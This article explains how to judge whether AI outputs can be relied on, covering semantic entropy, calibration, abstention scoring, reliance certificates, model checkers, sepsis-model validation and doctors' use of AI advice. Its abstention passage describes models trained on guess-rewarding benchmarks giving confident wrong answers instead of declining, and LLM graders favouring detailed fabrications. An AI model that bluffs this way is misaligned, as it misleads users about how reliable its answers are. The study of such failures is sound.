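If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If five share one meaning, three share another and two share a third, it is 1.03. If all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

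Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, biology, simple maths problems and other questions, using several open models from 2023. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79 percent of the time. The figure was 69 percent for entropy based on wording, and would be 50 percent for guessing. The method sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. For example, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

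For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Disagreement among these answers indicated false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

A user can do a rough check by asking the same question several times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. In an invented example, a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. When asked each question ten times, it gives the same answer every time for 810 of the 900 questions it gets right and 40 of the 100 it gets wrong. About 5 percent of the consistent answers (40 of 850) are therefore wrong, compared with 40 percent of the inconsistent ones (60 of 150). If an error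 costs $5,000 and a check finds 90 percent of errors, checking a consistent answer is worth about $210 and checking an inconsistent one $1,800.

Repeating the question can't reveal the 40 errors the model makes every time. If the training text contains a common misconception, the model may repeat it in all ten answers. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* similarly argues that explanations can be invalid even when the model generates them with little uncertainty.

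### How much does a model's confidence mean?

An even easier check is to ask the model how sure it is. The answer is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare such a model to a well-calibrated weather forecaster. It rains on about 70 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain.

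Suppose a company records a model's confidence in 350 answers and later finds out which were right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 95% | 200 | 164 | 82% |

This invented model is well calibrated at 60 percent stated confidence but overconfident above that. It got 36 of the 200 answers with 95 percent stated confidence wrong, when 10 errors would be expected. The company can still use the model's stated confidence if it reads "95 percent" as "82 percent".

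Real models are often overconfident too, and the quality of their confidence estimates varies with the model, the task and the way people ask, according to earlier research cited by Vardi and Sedoc (2026) in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*. Training can make calibration worse. In OpenAI's results on multiple-choice questions, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer options closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

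Good calibration alone doesn't make a model's confidence useful for choosing what to check. If a model is right 75 percent of the time and its stated confidence is 75 percent for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers are wrong.

### When should a model decline to answer?

Abstention means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks to see how common it is for tests to reward guessing. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its criteria "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

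Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to penalise wrong answers accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives

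p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t

The model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points at 75 percent, and 9 points at 90 percent. (The paper gives 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its formula gives 3.) At a threshold of zero, there is no penalty, as in most current tests.

A user can work out her own threshold from what is at stake. If a right answer would save her $100 and a wrong one would cost her $900, she needs nine right answers to make up for one wrong one, so she should want an answer only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. She can state this threshold in her question, but Kalai and colleagues leave open whether current models would follow it correctly.

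Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a peer-reviewed version of the argument, in *Nature*. The argument doesn't show how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from tests that reward guessing, because developers can also reward honesty in other ways.

An accuracy score doesn't show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57 percent of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis. This was the highest score any model had achieved. But when GPT-5.5 didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining.

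Out of 100 questions, that is about 57 right answers, 38 wrong ones and 5 abstentions. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the model would score 57 − 114 = −57, much worse than the 0 it would get for answering nothing. A model that gave the same 57 right answers and declined the other 43 questions would have the same accuracy but score 57. GPT-5.5 was wrong in about 40% of the answers it gave, not nine tenths of them. Newer models may abstain more often.

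### How abstention affects later advice

Abstention can also change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose first, then saw the AI's message and could change their choice. One group got advice every time. The other group had learned that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to help, and for two of the decisions the AI displayed "No advice available."

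The researchers then compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when both groups received advice:

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Compared with constant advice, abstention made self-rated experts more willing than the others to accept later advice. Acceptance fell among the others, but by too little to rule out chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted to abstention, so their reaction seems to have depended on how expert they felt.

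Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted it 57 percent of the time early in the session and 41 percent later. Among those who experienced abstentions, acceptance rose from 61 to 67 percent. This second group also reported less mental effort, which Wolczynski and colleagues think explains the difference. But they estimate that reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

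The AI's advice was always sound, so the study tested whether people would accept advice, not whether they could tell good advice from bad. The AI also abstained at random. If a real system abstains when it is likely to be wrong, people could also benefit from better advice, but they might trust the remaining advice too much. The session lasted only about 15 minutes, and only 115 participants counted as experts.

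### Testing advice that has no known right answer

Checking calibration requires knowing which answers were right. When nobody can tell whether a recommendation was right, Vardi and Sedoc propose testing how far it holds if someone repeats, rewords or changes the question, and recording the results in a "reliance certificate".

Take one of their examples, whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Suppose a model recommends a laptop. The certificate is based on four tests, shown here with invented results:

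| Test | What changes | Example | Model's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | The same question, ten more times | Laptop every time |
| T1 | Only the wording | The options in reverse order, or "which is worse?" | Laptop every time |
| T2 | The question becomes narrower | Engineering students, illustration students | Tablet for illustration students |
| T3 | The question becomes broader or moves to a related case | All students, high-school students | Laptop every time |

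A recommendation gets "No Warrant" if it reverses in T0 or T1, since the model doesn't reliably prefer either option even for the original question. If the first reversal comes in T2, as it does here, the recommendation gets "Conditional Warrant", even if it passes T3. It gets "Basic Warrant" if it reverses only in T3, and "Strong Warrant" if it never reverses.

The user can use the category to decide what to find out next. Someone buying for a particular student should ask what she studies before accepting the laptop recommendation. A reversal in T3 would be a reason not to apply the same advice to the student's younger brother, but it would not count against buying a laptop for a college student.

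Vardi and Sedoc automated the procedure. A small language model wrote the variations, and each certificate took about 30 more questions. They tested it on seven models with 100 either-or questions about everyday and professional choices. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got "No Warrant" on 25 of them, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got it on 81.

The certificate often did not match the models' stated confidence. Two models reported 100 percent confidence in their answers about whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat venue, but both failed T0 and T1. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45 percent confidence about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet its recommendation passed all four tests.

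Vardi and Sedoc tested whether the categories mean anything by asking people the same 100 questions. For six of the seven models, people agreed with one another more on questions where the model's recommendation had a stronger certificate, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. For the seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was too weak to rule out chance. This evidence is useful but limited, because people can agree and be wrong. They can also disagree on questions that measurements could answer, as when they split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person.

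The researchers also used 40 questions that experts had already sorted into the four categories. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the experts' category 60 percent of the time, and the weakest of the six models tested did so 30 percent of the time. The experts had identified a better option for 30 of the questions, and on those, every recommendation that got at least "Conditional Warrant" agreed with them. This is encouraging, although 30 questions is a small sample.

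A certificate can make a recommendation look better supported than it is. Eight narrower questions may miss the one that matters, such as whether the student's course requires software that runs only on a laptop. A model that always gives the same answer could also pass every test. If a model consistently favours applicants from famous universities, repeating and rewording the question may only reproduce the bias. Vardi and Sedoc suggest first trying a model on many different questions to see whether it puts nearly everything in the same category. So far they have tested the method only on choices between two options.

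### Using a second model as a checker

Many users ask a second model to check the first one's answer. This takes little effort, and since judging an answer can be easier than writing one, a model may catch mistakes it could have made itself. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a related technique in which a model checks its own facts before giving a final answer.

A second model used as a checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong. A checker that catches 80 percent of the errors leaves 20. But if 50 of the errors come from misconceptions that both models learned, the checker may approve all of those and catch only 40 of the other 50, leaving 60 errors. An approved answer looks the same to the user in either case.

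Choosing a model from another company may not solve this, because companies train their models on much of the same text. The nine judges in the study that Hill cites were far from independent. That study doesn't give a user the rate of shared errors for her own kind of question, so she would have to measure it on cases with known answers, using mistakes the first model really made. If she invents the mistakes, the checker may catch nearly all of them and still miss the mistakes that both models tend to make.

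Checkers can also reward confidence or detail instead of accuracy. Kalai and colleagues found that four of the ten benchmarks they examined use language models to grade answers, and they warn that these graders may sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that using one model to grade another can strengthen the incentive to produce detailed fabrications.

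A second model is more useful if it looks for evidence that the user can check herself. The bakery's owner could give the model the van's lease and ask it to find every clause that could add to the cost, instead of asking whether the advice is right. If it points to a mileage limit in clause 14, she can read the clause and work out the charge. If it finds nothing, she has learned much less, because it may have missed the clause too.

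## How should a system be tested before people rely on it?

Checking outputs one at a time works for someone who asks a model an occasional question. A hospital that wants software to watch every patient needs to know beforehand how often the software will be wrong and whether patients will do better because of it. To find out, the hospital should define the task, choose an outcome to measure and test the system on its own past cases. It should then run the system alongside current practice without showing staff the outputs, compare staff working with and without it in a trial, and keep measuring afterwards.

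### Defining the task

"Predicting sepsis" is too vague a task to test. Sepsis is life-threatening: the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but an alert helps only if it reaches a doctor or nurse who has not yet recognised the condition, while there is still time to act. The hospital therefore has to decide who will receive the alert and what they should do in response. It also has to measure how quickly its staff recognise sepsis now, because the realistic alternative to the system is current practice. It should write down in advance what result would be good enough, because a disappointing result can start to seem acceptable once the hospital has paid for the software.

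### A model that predicted the wrong outcome

US health systems use predictive models to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra appointments and help from specialised nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used model that predicted the cost of each patient's care. They obtained the model's scores and the medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring in the top 3 percent for its programme and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

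The model did not use race, and its cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients with the median score, care the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A hospital that tested the model only on cost, the outcome it was trained to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

But the programme was meant for people who needed care, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared the scores with patients' health. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Possible reasons include poverty, difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases. The model correctly predicted that Black patients would cost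 less, so it ranked them below healthier White patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same data. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7 percent under the chronic-condition model. The chronic-condition model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs instead of 16.5 percent, but that is a small loss for a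 programme meant to manage illness.

Review by doctors corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of enrolled patients, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. The doctors mainly saw patients the model had selected. An evaluator can catch a wrong target before this happens by scoring the model against a second outcome that is closer to the programme's purpose, even if it is harder to measure.

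### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 1 percent of them have. The test detects 90 percent of the people who are ill (its sensitivity) and clears 95 percent of those who are healthy (its specificity).

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15 percent. The test gives the correct answer for 9,495 people, so its accuracy is about 95 percent. A test that never raised an alarm would be 99 percent accurate and would find nobody.

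The share of alarms that are right is called the positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the people tested. With base rate b, sensitivity s and specificity c,

positive predictive value = sb / [sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)]

If 10 percent of the people were ill, the same test would give 900 true and 450 false alarms, so 67 percent of its alarms would be right. A vendor that tests its product in a specialist clinic, where many patients have the disease, can therefore honestly report a higher percentage of correct alarms than a family doctor will get. The AUC does not reveal this problem, because it measures only how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. The 2025 review *Transforming sepsis management* recommends measuring sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold that would trigger alerts in practice.

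A test also needs enough cases. If a system makes no errors in 300 cases, its true error rate could still be about 1 percent. A system with an error rate of p gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, one can set this probability at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Showing that a system errs less than once in 1,000 cases would take about 3,000 cases without an error, and more if any errors occur.

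The rule applies separately to each group of cases. If only 10 of the 300 patients were pregnant, a perfect result is compatible with an error rate of about 26 percent among pregnant patients (calculated with the exact formula, which is more accurate than the rule for so few cases). The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will handle later, so a perfect result on 300 easy cases shows very little about its error rate on hard ones.

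### What a benchmark score shows

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare models. They can save an organisation a lot of work, since a model that fails most of the questions in a field is unlikely to be useful there. A high score is harder to interpret because some questions may be faulty, and the answers may have been in the model's training data.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems, with automated tests that check whether a model has solved each one. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4 percent of these (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark) had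 flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models' training data had included some of the problems.

Flawed tests make scores too low and leaked problems make them too high, but the two errors don't simply cancel out. A model that has memorized the original programmer's solution can pass a test that wrongly rejects other correct solutions, and it will then score higher than a model that correctly solved the problem a different way.

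Even a perfect benchmark measures only how a model performs alone. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that such scores do not show what would happen if people used the system as an aid. In the Oxford experiment with medical scenarios, the models alone did far better than people using them. A hospital or company can use a benchmark to choose which systems to try, but before relying on one, it needs to test the system on recent cases of its own that the developers have never seen.

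### What happened to a sepsis model in new hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, a medical records software company, released a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, none of which Epic had used to develop it. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

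Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67 percent. It gave alerts for 6,971 stays. These figures imply that only about 12 percent of the alerts were right and that the model's overall accuracy was about 80 percent. A program that never gave an alert would have had an accuracy of 93 percent.

The comparison with current practice was less one-sided, because the model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic cited this number in the model's defence, saying that staff would probably have missed these patients otherwise. Finding them could be well worth the trouble, but it took about 38 alerts to find each one, and staff who receive that many false alarms may stop reading the alerts.

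Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which don't show precisely enough whether and when sepsis began. A hospital that asks only for the vendor's AUC could easily miss this difference.

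Timing turned out to matter even more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied 77,582 stays at Michigan and varied which of the model's predictions they counted:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
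| Only those before staff began to test or treat for it | 0.47 | 20% |

The model used data such as antibiotic orders, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, staff had started testing or treatment before the patient met the formal definition. An evaluator who counted every prediction would have credited the model with detecting sepsis that doctors already suspected. The model did no better than guessing before staff had acted, when an alert could have been most useful.

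Results also differed widely between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. This may be because sepsis is harder to recognise in patients who already have many other symptoms.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis and allowed each hospital to adjust the model using its own past cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems after they had made these adjustments. The new version did better than the old one at all four, but it still varied:

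| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that detects 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have missed many of the cases it caught. A hospital therefore has to test the model locally even when several others have published good results.

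### When past decisions hide the outcome

Hospital staff can eventually establish whether most patients had sepsis, but court records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. As *The Selective Labels Problem* points out, released defendants are not a random sample. Scoring a model only on them leaves out every defendant whom the judge jailed but the model would have released.

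In their study of bail decisions in New York City, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges release more people than others despite seeing similar defendants. In an invented example, a lenient and a strict judge are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 108 fail to appear in court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 88 fail to appear.

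1. The researchers take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. They know whether each of them appeared in court.
2. The model ranks these 900 by risk, and the researchers remove the 100 with the highest risk, as if the model had jailed them.
3. This leaves 800 people, the same number that the strict judge released. If only 64 of them failed to appear, compared with the strict judge's 88, the model chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did.

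Everyone in the comparison was released, so nobody has to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved. But the method depends on the two judges having similar defendants. It also can't test a model that would release people whom even the most lenient judge jailed, since no one knows what they would have done if released.

Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated using the model across the whole city. They estimated that it could reduce failures to appear by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by about two fifths without increasing failures to appear. These larger claims depend on the assumption that the people who were jailed would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. The researchers also trained another model to predict the judges' decisions and concluded that judges seemed to treat irrelevant variation between cases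 as if it were informative.

The choice of outcome matters here too. According to a US Department of Justice digest of the study by Kleinberg and colleagues, the model predicted failure to appear, which was the only lawful ground for the decision in New York's less serious cases. A judge who jailed a defendant for fear of violence would look mistaken by this measure if the defendant would have appeared in court. Lenders and employers can sometimes reduce the problem of hidden outcomes by accepting a small random group of applicants they would normally reject and recording how they do, but a court could hardly jail or release people at random to test a system.

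### Running the system silently

In a silent test, the system processes real cases as they arrive, but the staff don't see its output. The hospital records the system's recommendations and later compares them with what happened.

A live test can reveal faults that a test on old records misses, because a completed record contains everything that staff eventually entered, while a live system has only what they have entered so far. For example, the new Epic model can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour until the results of a standard blood count arrive. At Michigan, 30 percent of the patients with sepsis met the definition during that gap, so Wong and colleagues had to leave them out of the model's 60 percent detection rate, although a hospital would want to detect them.

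Testing a system silently also prevents it from affecting its own score. The researchers counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If a mistaken alert persuaded a doctor to do both, the patient could be counted as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care. Instead, they checked whether the recorded rate of sepsis had changed after the switch. It had not, which makes serious distortion less likely.

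A hospital should run the silent test before it installs any alerts, since it may be unwilling to turn them off later. If the system performs badly, the hospital can abandon it without having harmed anyone. A good result shows that the recommendations are accurate, but not that staff will use them well.

### Testing people and the system together

Finding out how staff respond requires a trial in which chance determines who gets the system's help. If wards could choose, the keenest might also have the best staff, and this confounding would make the system look more useful than it is. The trial should measure what happens to patients as well as what doctors decide, because an alert helps a patient only through something that a doctor or nurse does. If a trial finds no benefit, the recommendations may be poor, or they may be good ones that reach staff too late or in a form they ignore. (The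 next section describes a trial in Kenyan clinics.)

Wang and Baiocchi argue that such trials should also measure how people change as they use the system. They may come to accept its advice without thinking, grow tired of its alerts, or learn when it tends to be wrong. Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with changes like these. They propose separating four effects, shown here with invented results for doctors who make a diagnosis:

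| Doctors' experience | Correct diagnoses per 100 |
|---|---|
| Never had the system | 80 |
| Using it for the first time | 86 |
| Using it after six months of regular use | 83 |
| Working without it after six months of regular use | 76 |

- The immediate effect is the benefit on first use: 86 − 80 = +6.
- The habituation effect is the change that comes with regular use: 83 − 86 = −3.
- The global effect compares regular use with never having the system: 83 − 80 = +3. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
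- The skilling effect compares doctors who have lost access to the system with those who never had it: 76 − 80 = −4.

In a one-day trial, this system would appear twice as beneficial as it is in the long run. The hospital would also miss that its doctors had become worse at diagnosing without help, which would matter whenever the system was unavailable.

In many trials, researchers decide at random for each patient whether the doctor sees the system's advice. This is convenient, but the same doctor then treats both groups. If she has become dependent on the system, she will do worse without its advice, and the system will seem more helpful than it is. If she has learned to ignore alerts because she gets too many, the trial may underestimate how useful a single alert would be to someone who had never seen one.

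Assigning each doctor to work with or without the system throughout the trial avoids mixing the two groups, but can't separate all four effects. Wang and Baiocchi therefore suggest adding doctors who start using the system at different times and others who stop at different times. On any given day, researchers can then compare new, experienced and former users, and doctors who have never used the system. But dividing doctors among so many groups makes each estimate less precise, so the trial needs more doctors.

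The design also assumes that the system stays the same throughout. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model halfway through, the doctors are then learning to use a different system, and results from the first half may not apply to the second.

### Watching for changes after the launch

A system's performance can decline even if nobody changes it, because the cases it handles change. This is called drift. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an investigation by the news site STAT that found a sepsis algorithm had become much less accurate over time. The article attributes the decline to changes in the mix of patients during the COVID-19 pandemic.

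Some signs of drift appear before any outcomes are known. The hospital can track how many alerts the system gives each week, how often staff dismiss them, and whether patients' ages or test results have shifted. A sudden change is a reason to check recent cases by hand, though it doesn't prove that the system is failing. A software update or a new blood test should prompt the same check, and a large update may justify another silent test.

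Outcomes become harder to interpret once people act on the system's advice. If alerts lead to early treatment that prevents sepsis, many correct alerts will look false. Wong and colleagues note that this problem has no standard solution. Where the stakes are low enough, testers could keep hiding the output for a small random share of cases for comparison. Withholding sepsis alerts that have been shown to save lives would be hard to justify.

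Even with clear outcomes, a decline is slow to show up in small samples. Suppose an insurer's system gets 4 percent of freezer claims wrong, and staff check 100 claims a month and investigate if they find eight or more errors. Chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 5 percent of months. But if the error rate doubles to 8 percent, staff will have only about a 55 percent chance of noticing in any given month. Checking 400 claims a month and investigating at 24 errors would raise that chance to more than 90 percent, with a false alarm in about 3 percent of months. The insurer also has to decide who can switch the system off, and make sure that enough handlers can still assess a claim without it.

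## How do doctors decide when to follow an AI system?

Doctors don't seem to have a reliable way of telling when an AI system is right. In experiments and in clinics, they have followed wrong advice given before they had formed an opinion, and ignored sound advice that contradicted what they had already written down. How much this matters and how good the evidence is both depend on the task.

In a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 81 percent of doctors said they used AI in their work. Uses include documenting conversations with patients and finding the latest research (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). The AMA's figure for diagnosis is only 17 percent, according to Digital Health Insights.

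### Reading images

The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual double reading or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

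The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Chance could easily explain this difference, which AusDoc's headline reported as a 12 percent cut. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The researchers had set out only to rule out a rise of more than 20 percent, which they narrowly did.

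Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and gave no more false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. These percentages imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, when some would have been harder to treat, and others might never have harmed the woman. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI can save radiologists' time, but it doesn't show how many deaths AI prevents.

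In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. The AI system's score determined how much human attention each one received, so a second radiologist could look before anyone had to choose between the AI's reading and a colleague's.

Radiologists do less well when they have to combine an AI system's estimate with their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists cases with and without AI predictions, and with and without contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves.

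An invented example shows why it matters whether the AI's evidence is independent of the doctor's. Suppose one in ten patients with certain symptoms has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, or a 40 percent chance. The AI also reports signs of pneumonia. If it has found separate evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 36 to 9, or an 80 percent chance. But if it is responding to the same shadow, the chance is still 40 percent, and a radiologist who counts the shadow twice will be far too confident.

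Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would not fix both mistakes, because one makes them give its opinion too little weight and the other can make them give it too much. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI advice. The cardiologist Eric Topol and the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar have also urged radiologists to divide the work, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

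Some radiologists benefit from AI advice. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed data on 227 radiologists who had read chest X-rays with and without AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, the ones who improved more with AI were those whose confidence more closely matched how often they were right. This may be because radiologists who know which of their own readings are doubtful also know when they need another opinion.

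How often radiologists disagree with an AI system changes as they use it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12 percent. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all, so a patient's diagnosis could depend on which radiologist read the scan.

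The radiologists also diagnosed some clots that the software had not flagged. When these patients had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the software agreed 54 percent of the time that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

### Diagnosing from written records

Language models have done very well at diagnosis when they work from text. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models, which are now two years old. One experiment used the records of 76 patients from an emergency department in Boston. The model and two senior doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three stages, as more information became available. Two other doctors graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from the model.

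| Stage | Model | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages show how often each list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it. The model's lead was widest when patients arrived and the least information was available. At that point, its lists met that standard for nine more patients than the lists of the better of the two doctors.

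These were real, untidy records, so the result is more convincing than a score on textbook cases. But the doctors in the comparison, like the model, could only read about the patients, while a doctor in the room can also see how distressed a patient is. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency doctors are often less concerned with naming the disease than with deciding who needs treatment first and who can go home. In a separate set of teaching cases, the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing diagnoses too dangerous to miss.

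The experiment compared the model with doctors but did not test how doctors would use its advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied this with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on the differences. On written cases, doctors scored 75 percent with ordinary resources, 82 percent when the AI gave a second opinion and 85 percent when the AI gave its analysis first. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who used it.

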